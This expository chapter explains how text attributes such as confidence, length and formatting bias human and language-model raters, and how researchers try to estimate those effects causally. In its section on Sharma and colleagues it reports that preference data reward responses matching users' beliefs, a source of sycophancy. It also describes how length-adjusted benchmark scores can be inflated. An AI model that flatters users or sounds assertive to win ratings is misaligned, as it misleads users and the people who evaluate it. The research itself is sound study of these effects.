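Raters' explanations are weak evidence about halo, though, because the raters may be under its influence. A rater who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will write that it is more accurate, and that explanation will be counted under correctness. The guide had also told raters to weigh instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, so their explanations may partly repeat the guide.

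### Marking down facts in an answer to the wrong question

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found a way to worsen raters' impression of a text without making it less true. They collected responses to prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions or explanations of how to do something. Four language models of the time wrote most of the responses, and the rest were human-written references. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained each of ten types of error. A different group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5.

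Raters also saw some responses that belonged to other prompts, such as a request for a recipe followed by a summary of a news story. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely than usual to contain false statements or to contradict itself. Raters had explicit instructions to judge factuality regardless of the request, and to pass a response on factuality if it was correct but off the subject.

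The crowdworkers rightly marked the misplaced responses down for irrelevance and for misrepresenting the request. They didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression of a response and then expected to find errors in it.

Part of this can be explained without halo. What a sentence claims can depend on the question it answers, so "It opened in 1932" may be true of one bridge and false of another. A rater who reads a misplaced response as an answer to the prompt above it could fairly call it false. But whether a response contradicts itself depends only on the response. The increase in reported contradictions is therefore better evidence of halo, and the objection by Murphy and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because the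 mismatch could not have made the texts contradict themselves.

The same data also contain weaker evidence. The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, which almost always correlated more strongly with the errors than the second group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people who have just looked for particular errors give those errors more weight. Halo would produce the same difference, since an overall impression can link one person's two scores more easily than two people's scores. So would missed errors, since missing an error affects both of a person's scores. Whatever the cause, a correlation between attributes is likely to be larger if the same people scored both.

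In a regression, refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The smaller effect of factual errors could mean that raters often failed to find them, which looks likely given the second experiment, or that raters don't mind false statements very much.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions about style. They instructed the models to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to respond authoritatively and persuasively, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The models wrote 1,500 responses, some without any style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

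Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table compares how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found each type of error, as a percentage of responses, excluding refusals. "Inconsistency" means misrepresenting information in the request.

| Style instruction | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
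|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As the responses became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors, while the researchers found more. The crowdworkers reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in the uncertain responses, but less than a tenth as often in the authoritative ones.

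Labelling errors like these would spoil a comparison of confident and hedged answers that are meant to be equally correct. The researchers' figures imply that, among the responses crowdworkers marked as factual, at least 22% of the authoritative ones contain a factual error, compared with at least about 6% of the uncertain ones.

It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to tone. The instruction to sound uncertain was fat-handed, meaning that it changed more than tone. It raised the proportion of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made the remaining answers shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be false. Leaving out the refusals could also skew the comparison, because a model may refuse the harder requests and answer the easier ones. The remaining uncertain answers could then contain fewer errors, or more obvious ones, for reasons unrelated to how raters respond to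 hedging.

The researchers' own check was also small, with 300 responses spread over five conditions, or about 60 each. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore roughly eight responses, too few to be sure that the authoritative instruction made the models less accurate. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in authoritative text is better, because it rests on the gap between their judgments and the researchers', which appears for inconsistency as well as factual errors. But the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they say their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

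The crowdworkers reported about the same rate of factual errors in simple and complex responses, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. The crowdworkers also tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive, and unassertive answers as less complex.

Across the responses, assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68 and complexity at 0.53. Separate groups gave the assertiveness ratings and the overall scores, so the 0.68 cannot come from one person's private impression, though it could come from an impression that most readers share. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction is unclear, because raters may like assertive answers or may perceive good answers as assertive. The wording of the task makes the second possibility quite plausible. The rating form labelled the attribute "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response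 was, and people probably find an answer more persuasive if they think it is good.

Raters gave longer responses higher quality scores until repetition became a problem, and they reported more factual errors in both short and long responses than in medium-length ones. Long responses are likely to contain more errors because they make more claims. Very short responses make fewer claims, so the extra errors raters reported in them could reflect a halo effect from a disappointing answer. They could also be real errors, if models answered briefly when they lacked the relevant information. No experiment here changed length alone, so the cause remains uncertain.

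The researchers also found that, at a given overall score, responses from Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores in another way. They treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence can't be stronger than that, because the models differed in too many other ways. The comparison does show that some good responses don't sound especially assertive, so the two attributes can be separated in text even though they usually go together.

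These percentages describe models and crowdworkers from 2023, and there is no reason to expect today's models to make errors at the same rates. Raters probably still have the same difficulty, since checking a fact takes longer than noticing a tone.

### Halo in language models that grade essays

Language models now do much of the rating, and a researcher can have them score the same text many times under different conditions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) wrote down the hypotheses and tests in advance, then had 12 models grade student essays. The main set was 977 Portuguese essays written by students practicing for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored them on the exam's five competencies.

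To get around the problem of true correlation, Sunkavalli measured residual halo. A statistical model first predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. This prediction should already account for the fact that good essays tend to be good at everything. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction, and residual halo is the average correlation between residuals on different competencies. The residuals are correlated if a judge who gives an essay an unexpectedly high score on one competency also tends to do so on the others.

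The judges' raw scores had correlations from 0.48 to 0.79, a good part of which went away once essay quality was in the model. The residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli's comparison group, trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays, averaged about 0.15. The judges therefore appeared more prone to halo, by slightly more than the 0.10 margin set in advance.

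But the humans and the judges had rated different essays, in different languages, on different attributes. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays too and analyzed all the raters' scores in one statistical model. The result reversed, with the judges showing less residual halo than the humans. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, the judges' median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans.

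The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model changed. This is probably because the model estimates each essay's overall quality from the scores it is given. When it includes only the two humans, a generous impression that they share raises the estimate of quality instead of appearing as halo. When eleven judges are added, their scores dominate the estimate, so a human who likes an essay more than they do has high residuals on every attribute, which appear as halo.

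Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people, and notes that the second comparison was not part of the original plan. The episode supports Murphy and colleagues rather well. Residual halo is a more refined index than a raw correlation, but it still depends on an estimate of the truth that comes from the raters.

A smaller experiment in the same study compared two ways of scoring using the same judges. Six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate request instead of all five at once. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a decrease. Since the essays hadn't changed, true correlation between the competencies cannot explain the drop. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of random variation shared by scores in the same reply. Still, scoring everything together seems to add to the correlation, and anyone who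 collects ratings can split up the task.

### Judges that let one attribute influence another

Scoring attributes separately may reduce their influence on one another without removing it. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested language models that mostly scored one attribute at a time. The texts were news and review summaries, stories, and chat responses that people had already scored on four to six attributes.

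Their measure, CorrGap, relies on texts that are good in one respect and bad in others. Suppose a judge has to score summaries for factual consistency but lets fluency influence the result. It will do well enough on summaries that are good or bad at both, but worse on a fluent summary full of mistakes or a clumsy one that gets everything right. CorrGap compares the judge's accuracy on texts where the two qualities match with its accuracy on texts where they differ, in four steps.

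- For each text, find how far its human score on the target attribute is from its scores on the other attributes, using percentiles so that the scales are comparable.
- Among texts with the same human score on the target attribute, put the half with the larger differences in one group and the half with the smaller differences in another.
- In each group, calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores on the target attribute.
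- Take the difference between the two correlations.

Splitting the texts within each score level gives both groups a similar range of target scores. Otherwise, one group might be harder to rank because its texts were closer in quality.

Every judge that Li and Chaturvedi tested had a significant gap on at least some attributes. The average gap ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model and the scoring procedure. That is large, given that the judges' average correlation with human scores was only 0.21 to 0.43. Whenever a gap was significant, the judge was less accurate on the texts with uneven scores. Larger models were generally more accurate but did not necessarily have smaller gaps.

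Telling the judges to ignore the other attributes made almost no difference. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the average gap went from 0.183 to 0.186. Having a model delete irrelevant remarks from the judge's written reasoning before the judge gave a score helped somewhat more, reducing the gap to 0.164. Scoring all the attributes at once increased the gap considerably for one model and slightly for another, but reduced it slightly for a third, so the benefit Sunkavalli found from separate requests may not be general.

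The method assumes that the human scores are right. If the human raters also let their view of one attribute affect their scores on another, a gap might reflect their errors instead of the judge's. Li and Chaturvedi checked this by comparing how well the human raters agreed on the two groups of texts. They reasoned that halo would affect some people more than others, so it should reduce agreement on the texts with uneven scores. Agreement was similar in both groups, so they concluded that the human raters were less likely to be affected.

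The check addresses the worry that the uneven scores were mostly careless mistakes, which would have lowered agreement among raters on those texts and made the judges seem less accurate than they were. But it is weak evidence that people are free of halo, for two reasons. Raters who are all swayed by the same confident tone will agree with one another. The human scores also determine which texts go into which group. If a fluent summary misleads raters into giving it high marks for consistency as well, its scores are even, and it goes into the group that isn't examined for halo.

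Good agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that they catch errors, as the 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues illustrates. In the first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers considered this good. In the second, crowdworkers recruited in the same way reported factual errors in 4.3% of the ordinary responses, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

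## Estimating an attribute's effect from existing texts

Researchers who already have thousands of rated responses can try to isolate an attribute's effect without changing any text. If the only attributes are confidence and correctness, they can simply compare confident and hedged answers that are equally correct. With twenty attributes, hardly any two responses differ in only one, so researchers usually fit a regression, which estimates every attribute's effect at once from responses that differ in several.

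### Regressing choices on many attributes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a regression to investigate whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. Their data were 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 24 attributes, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's stated beliefs, and could also judge them about the same.

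The regression resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with attributes in place of rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₄φ₂₄).

Here φ₁ is 1 if response A has more of the first attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are about the same. The coefficient α₁ therefore describes a pair in which A has more of the first attribute and the responses tie on the other 23. The strongest attributes raised a response's chance of winning such a pair from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest attributes, and being truthful also helped.

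The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. This accuracy supports the list of attributes as a whole but is weak evidence for any single coefficient, because two sets of coefficients can give the attributes different weights and still predict nearly the same choices.

To read a coefficient as a causal effect, we have to assume that the list includes every confounder and that GPT-4 labelled the attributes correctly. Sharma and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong but don't consider this a significant problem, because the dataset is large. This seems mistaken, because more data reduces the noise in the estimates but not the bias from a mislabelled confounder. The careless fact-checker in the 1,000-response example would bias the result just as much with a million responses. GPT-4's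 errors also may not be random. If it tends to mislabel assertive answers as truthful, the coefficient for truthfulness includes some of the effect of assertiveness.

The formula also assumes that an attribute always has the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) casts doubt on this for agreement. It reports a reanalysis of HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred responses that validated the user somewhat more, but ties were common, the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A single coefficient for agreement averages over raters who like flattery and raters who like being told they are right when they are. Including truthfulness in the regression helps separate these groups only if the truthfulness labels are accurate, and it doesn't help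 when the user has expressed a taste or a plan that is neither true nor false.

### When attributes rise and fall together

Correlated attributes also make the coefficients less precise, and for two attributes we can calculate by how much. Suppose both have variance 1 and their correlation is r. In a linear regression on n responses, the variance of each estimated coefficient is

s² / (n(1 − r²)),

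where s² is the variance in ratings that the attributes don't explain. With uncorrelated attributes it would be s²/n, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − r²).

Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943. Its square is 0.889, so the multiplier is 1/0.111, or about 9, and the standard error is about 3 times as large. An analyst would need 9,000 responses to separate the two effects as precisely as 1,000 responses would if the attributes were uncorrelated. (Confidence and correctness have a correlation of 0.8 in the 1,000-response example, and 1 − 0.64 is 0.36, which is why those responses were worth only 360.)

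The combined effect of the two attributes is much easier to estimate than their separate effects. At a correlation of 0.943, the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is almost six times that of their sum. An analyst could be quite sure that improving both attributes raises the rating by two points but have little idea how much each contributes.

This problem at least widens the confidence intervals. The intervals don't account for errors in measuring the attributes, though, and high correlations make those errors more damaging. Suppose that the true values of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, that raters care only about correctness, and that a tenth of the variance in the measured correctness scores is random error. Even if helpfulness is measured perfectly, the regression will give correctness half its true coefficient and give helpfulness,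 which has no effect, a coefficient almost as large as that half. Collecting more responses will narrow the confidence intervals around these coefficients without correcting them.

Sharma and colleagues looked for such problems by checking the correlations between their estimated coefficients. All were weak except the one between agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs, so they reported the combined effect of those two attributes. But this check can miss a whole group of related attributes. If every pair of the 24 attributes had a correlation of 0.9, as a strong halo effect might produce, the correlation between any two coefficients would be only about −0.04, but the variance of each coefficient would be almost ten times as large as with uncorrelated attributes.

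Their other checks are more convincing. They repeated the analysis without a sixth of the data, and without some of the attributes. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the most predictive attributes, though being authoritative was sometimes more predictive. The result is probably not an accident of the sample, but none of these checks would detect a consistent error in GPT-4's labels.

### Adjusting model rankings for length and style

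Regression is also a common way to adjust rankings of language models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, gave each model 805 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the responses with those of a fixed baseline model. A model could improve its score just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its usual responses was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

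They therefore fitted a regression to the judge's preferences with three terms, for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the difference),

where the tanh function makes additional length matter less when the difference is already large. To get the adjusted win rate, they set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the predictions. The baseline model's win rate then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

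The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena ranking had no adjustment for length at the time, so the increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than people did, but it doesn't show that the adjusted score measures quality with the effect of length removed.

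Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the length-adjusted win rate. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The data then contained almost no good short responses or bad long ones, so the regression extrapolated to those cases and attributed the failures to length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

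In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced its own adjustment, described in *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length and the numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then normalized the features to make their coefficients comparable.

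| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, the answer that is one unit longer on the normalized scale has a 56% chance of winning. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, presumably because answers with lists are usually longer. Both coefficients may be right, since the larger one describes lists together with the length that usually accompanies them, while the smaller one describes lists in answers of equal length. The adjustment also moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the ranking and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

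Because every model has its own term, the length coefficient depends on whether a model does better when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. This controls for some models being both better and wordier, but not for other differences between one model's answers. As LMSYS points out, step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes the value of the reasoning, so adjusting for length removes some of that value from the scores of models that reason at length.

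The practice has since spread to other features and rankings. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and sentiment to the Chatbot Arena features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The site, now called Arena, cautions that this analysis is still observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

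Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the adjustments are still being revised. In August 2025 the site returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases, one towards the model shown on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Position is much easier to adjust for than length, since being on the left doesn't make an answer better. The company advantage is less clear, because a related model may be better at continuing the conversation.

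### Adjusting for a consequence of the attribute

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Mediator is the better word, because the choice of model affects the length of the answer and not the other way round. Although the regressions are very similar, adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect itself, rather than a distortion as adjusting for a confounder would. That may be intended in a model ranking, if the aim is to compare models as though they wrote equally long answers.

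Holding other attributes fixed is often a mistake when the aim is to find an attribute's full effect. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, state the standard rule that the variables held fixed must not include any consequence of the treatment. Suppose raters like worked examples, and adding one makes an answer longer. Comparing answers of equal length then measures the effect of replacing other material with a worked example, which may be smaller than the effect of adding one. Scale AI's adjustment for loading time could have a similar effect on its length coefficient. If long answers take longer to load and people dislike waiting, that coefficient leaves out the effect of the wait on their preferences.

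Some attributes in Sharma and colleagues' regression may be consequences of others. For example, the regression includes both authoritativeness and persuasiveness, and an authoritative answer is probably more persuasive. The coefficient for authoritativeness therefore excludes any effect it has on preferences through persuasiveness, so making answers more authoritative might have a larger effect than the coefficient indicates.

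Adjustment can also make an attribute appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a dataset has 250 responses in each combination of confident or hedged and correct or wrong, and raters give 8 to every correct response and 4 to every wrong one. Confident and hedged responses both average 6, so a simple comparison correctly shows no effect of confidence. Now suppose the analyst holds persuasiveness fixed, and readers find a response persuasive if it is confident, correct or both. The persuasive responses include all 500 confident ones, half of which are wrong, so they average 6. They also include 250 hedged ones, all correct, which average 8, so confidence appears to lower ratings by two points.

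Statisticians call persuasiveness a collider in this case because it has two causes. Among persuasive responses, a hedged one must be correct, or it would not have been persuasive. Keith and colleagues list two open questions: whether a text can contain both confounders and colliders, and whether an analyst could then adjust only for the confounders. Anyone who adjusts for the whole text faces this problem.

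### When the rest of the text reveals the attribute

Nobody can list every confounder, so an analyst may try to adjust for the whole text. A language model can convert each response into a long series of numbers, called a representation, that reflects its topic, style and much else. The analyst then compares responses with similar representations, but these usually reflect the attribute under study as well. If a representation retains the words "I think", it shows that the response is hedged, and no confident response will have the same representation.

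Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove how severe this can be. Their result concerns the propensity, which is the probability that a text has the attribute given its representation. A propensity near 0 or 1 means that there is almost nothing to compare the text with. Let R be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve in predicting the attribute from the representation. Then, for any a between 0 and ½,

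share of texts with a propensity between a and 1 − a ≤ R/a.

If a text's propensity lies between a and 1 − a, even the best guess about whether it has the attribute is wrong with probability at least a. If a share s of texts are like this, the overall error rate R is at least s × a, so s is at most R/a. With an error rate of 1% and a = 0.1, at most 10% of texts have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, so at least 90% are nearly certain to have the attribute or nearly certain to lack it. R cannot exceed a classifier's error rate on new texts, apart from sampling error, so an analyst can check this in practice.

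An earlier proposal was to adjust for much less of the text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, train a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the attribute, then adjust only for those two predictions. Features of a text that don't change the expected outcome cannot confound the comparison, so in principle nothing else is needed. Texts on quite different subjects can have the same two predictions, so a group of texts with matching predictions is more likely to include some with the attribute and some without it.

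They estimate a controlled direct effect, which leaves out any effect the attribute has through parts of the text that depend on both the attribute and something else. For example, if the way people describe their problem depends on both how polite they are and what the problem is, the effect of that description doesn't count as an effect of politeness.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect, which was either 0 or 1. Its average error was at most 0.114, compared with up to 0.563 for a simpler method that uses the predicted outcomes alone. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, although the simpler method's intervals almost never did.

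They also applied the method to complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response than rude ones. After the adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. I would not put much weight on that interval, given how often the intervals missed the true effect in the simulations. The simpler method gave almost the same estimate, 19.5 points, but it performed poorly in the simulations, so the agreement isn't very reassuring. Both methods also have to predict how a company would have responded to a rude version of a polite complaint, an outcome the data doesn't include.

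Neubrander and colleagues found that the two predictions can still reveal the attribute. When they used Gui and Veitch's method on another set of Amazon reviews, only 2% to 6% of the reviews typically had propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. They instead mask the words that define the attribute before creating the representation. With "loved" and "hated" masked, for example, a positive book review can resemble a negative one.

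The first test of this used simulated documents represented by topic, with masking done by deleting the defining words. The true effect was 0.5. Without adjustment, the average estimate was too high by 0.110. Weighting the documents by propensities from the full text reduced the error only to 0.090, because nearly all the propensities were extreme. With masking, the error was 0.009 and only 1.7% of the propensities were extreme.

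Removing all information about the attribute from the representation worked no better than making no adjustment. Confounders are correlated with the attribute, so removing everything that predicts the attribute also removes the confounders.

For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace the words with blanks during training, which preserves the order and context of the other words. They then apply the trained model to the original text. In Amazon reviews with simulated yes-or-no outcomes, this reduced the error from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak, but only from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. Typically, between 87% and 98% of propensities were in the acceptable range, but this is partly because the training penalises extreme propensities, so it doesn't prove that the texts were comparable.

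Neubrander and colleagues also studied hedging in 8,000 complaints to the same consumer bureau. Before adjustment, hedged complaints were 3.3 points less likely to get a timely response. Masking reduced the difference to 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. They conclude that hedging has no effect on timeliness, but the interval includes the original difference of −3.3, so a small effect remains possible.

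Masking requires a list of words that mark the attribute. Such a list is easy to make for sentiment. A list for confidence is possible but incomplete, because removing "I think" and "probably" leaves sentences such as "records from the period disagree", which also show that the writer is unsure.

No list of words marks an answer as correct. "The bridge opened in 1932" can be true of one bridge and false of another. Deleting the year would hide whether the answer is correct, but it would also delete the answer. If the year stays in, a language model that knows when the bridge opened can represent the answer as right or wrong. A more knowledgeable model may capture confounders better, but its representation is also more likely to encode whether the answer is correct.

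### Changing the mix of texts

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, avoid the need for the missing texts by asking what would happen if texts with more of an attribute became more common, rather than what would happen if a particular text gained that attribute. This is a stochastic intervention, which changes the probabilities of different treatments without fixing a single treatment for everyone.

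Suppose four answers to a question are equally common and alike except in how confident they sound. The table gives each answer a confidence score, which could be the share of readers who would call it confident.

| Confidence score | Rating | Share in the confident mix | Share in the hedged mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 40% | 10% |

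We get the confident mix by multiplying each answer's original 25% share by its score and dividing by the average score, 0.5. We get the hedged mix the same way, using one minus the score. The average rating is 6.3 in the confident mix and 5.7 in the hedged mix, so the estimated effect, based only on ratings of existing answers, is 0.6.

The effect of 0.6 is much smaller than the two-point difference between the most and least confident answers because neither mix contains only one kind. It would also change if the original answers were more or less varied. A developer could use it to predict what would happen if a system gave more of the confident answers it already gives, but not what would happen if someone added "definitely" to one answer or made answers more confident than any in the data.

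The calculation still needs groups of texts that differ in the attribute but match in every other respect, and such groups are hard to find. Wibisono and Wang therefore allow a looser match, for example on content alone, provided that the remaining properties are balanced between high-scoring and low-scoring texts. Otherwise, the result is what they call a bundled policy. For example, shifting the mix towards confident answers might also shift it towards short ones. The estimate would then be valid for the combined effect of both changes, but not for the effect of confidence alone.

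They also let an algorithm choose the attribute by searching for the maximally influential feature, the one whose two mixes differ most in their outcomes. A plain search might pick a rare feature because of a few unusual texts, so theirs gives less weight to groups in which nearly all the texts have the feature or nearly all lack it. In one test, Wibisono and Wang used the formality of online comments to simulate how helpful the replies were. The feature the algorithm found scored 1.4 on their measure of influence, compared with 2.0 for perfect knowledge of formality and 0.24 for the best grouping by topic. This shows that the search can find an attribute known to matter, but since the outcomes were simulated, it isn't evidence that real readers reward formality.

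Outside such tests, the algorithm may find a mixture of attributes, such as direct address combined with concrete examples and short openings. Someone then has to read high-scoring and low-scoring texts and decide what to call the difference. Wibisono and Wang recommend the method mainly for exploration. They prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm gets closer to the best feature in the class it searches as the amount of data grows. But their confidence intervals cover only the influence of the feature it found, and don't show whether that feature is the best one.

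To limit the search to changes a writer could make, they separate a text's style from its content and hold the content fixed. This is difficult because existing representations of style also contain information about content. From those representations, they could tell whether a controlled review was about food or drink with 96% or 97% accuracy. Correctness suits this approach even less, because changing 1942 to 1932 changes what the answer says. An analyst could still shift the mix towards correct answers, but that would also change the claims in the answers, and might change how confident and detailed the answers are.

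## Why assigning texts at random does not isolate an attribute

Researchers usually try to avoid confounding by running an experiment. Someone who suspects that confident answers get more generous raters can assign answers to raters at random, so that the raters of confident and hedged answers are alike on average. This would solve the problem of the medical experts who write their own prompts and like jargon. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) point out in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that outside annotators often already get their texts at random, which in effect makes the dataset a randomized experiment.

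Random assignment doesn't change the answers, though. In the 1,000-response example, every rater cared only about correctness, so it made no difference who rated what. Because most confident answers were correct, they would still have averaged 3.2 points more than hedged ones.

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call an attribute such as confidence a latent treatment, meaning that a researcher can change it only by changing the text. They explain that every text also has latent treatments the researcher hasn't measured, and that randomizing who reads which text does not remove the link between these and the measured one.

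### Negative advertisements and turnout

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether negative campaign advertisements discourage people from voting. The advertisements also differ in whether they focus on policy, which the researcher hasn't recorded. The table shows how common each kind of advertisement is and what share of its readers vote.

| Advertisement | Share of advertisements | Turnout |
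|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points when the advertisement isn't about policy and by 11 points when it is. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the average effect is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−11) = −8 points.

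Now suppose the researcher assigns advertisements to voters at random and compares the two groups. A quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, so turnout among their readers is 0.25 × 39 + 0.75 × 35 = 36%. Two thirds of the other advertisements are about policy, so turnout among their readers is 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 40 = 46.7%. The difference is −10.7 points, a third larger than the true effect. The voters in the two groups are alike, but those who read a negative advertisement were also less likely to read about policy, and reading about policy raises turnout. A larger sample of voters would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

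### What has to be true of the texts

Fong and Grimmer prove that a simple difference in means gives the average effect under four assumptions.

- Each person's response depends only on the text that person reads.
- Who reads which text has nothing to do with how people would respond, and every text has some chance of reaching each reader.
- The measured treatment and some set of unmeasured treatments together account for everything in a text that affects the average response. Each combination of unmeasured treatments occurs both with and without the measured one.
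- Across the texts, the unmeasured treatments are either independent of the measured one or irrelevant to the average response.

Random assignment ensures that the text a person reads does not depend on who that person is. It does not make the unmeasured treatments independent of the measured one or irrelevant to the outcome. In the example, policy content is correlated with negativity and affects turnout. The simple comparison would have been correct if policy had been equally common in negative and other advertisements, or if it had made no difference to turnout. The same condition rules out omitted-variable bias in an observational study.

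The condition can't hold for every unmeasured treatment that someone could define. Fong and Grimmer give the example of a new "treatment" created by switching a fifth of the measured treatment's labels in each direction. It is correlated with both the original treatment and the outcome, but nobody would call it a rival explanation, because it's just a noisy copy. They therefore advise researchers to worry about treatments that are conceptually distinct from the one under study. Policy focus and negativity are clearly distinct from each other. Assertiveness and confidence are less clearly distinct, and someone has to decide whether they are separate attributes or two names for the same one before the experiment can have a right answer.

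### More readers or more texts

Social scientists often test the effect of a text with a vignette experiment, in which each person reads one of a few short descriptions. The usual advice is to write two versions identical except for the attribute of interest. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had a treatment that another attribute might alias, meaning that the two changed together across the texts, and 97% used only one text per condition. Five experiments used a conjoint design, which varies several listed attributes independently. None of these had the aliasing problem, but all five relied on a single wording.

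One experiment in the review tested whether appeals to ethnic identity encourage people to vote, and used an appeal to recycle as the comparison. The two texts differed in whether they made an ethnic appeal, whether they asked people to vote at all, and whether they mentioned the month of the election. Measuring these differences would not separate their effects, because with only two texts, each difference is perfectly correlated with the others.

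Even when two texts differ only in the attribute being studied, comparing them shows its effect for that pair, which may not match the average effect. A researcher who wrote two policy advertisements differing only in negativity would find an effect of −11 points, while one who wrote such a pair about a candidate's character might find −5. Each result would be correct for its texts, but neither is the average of −8.

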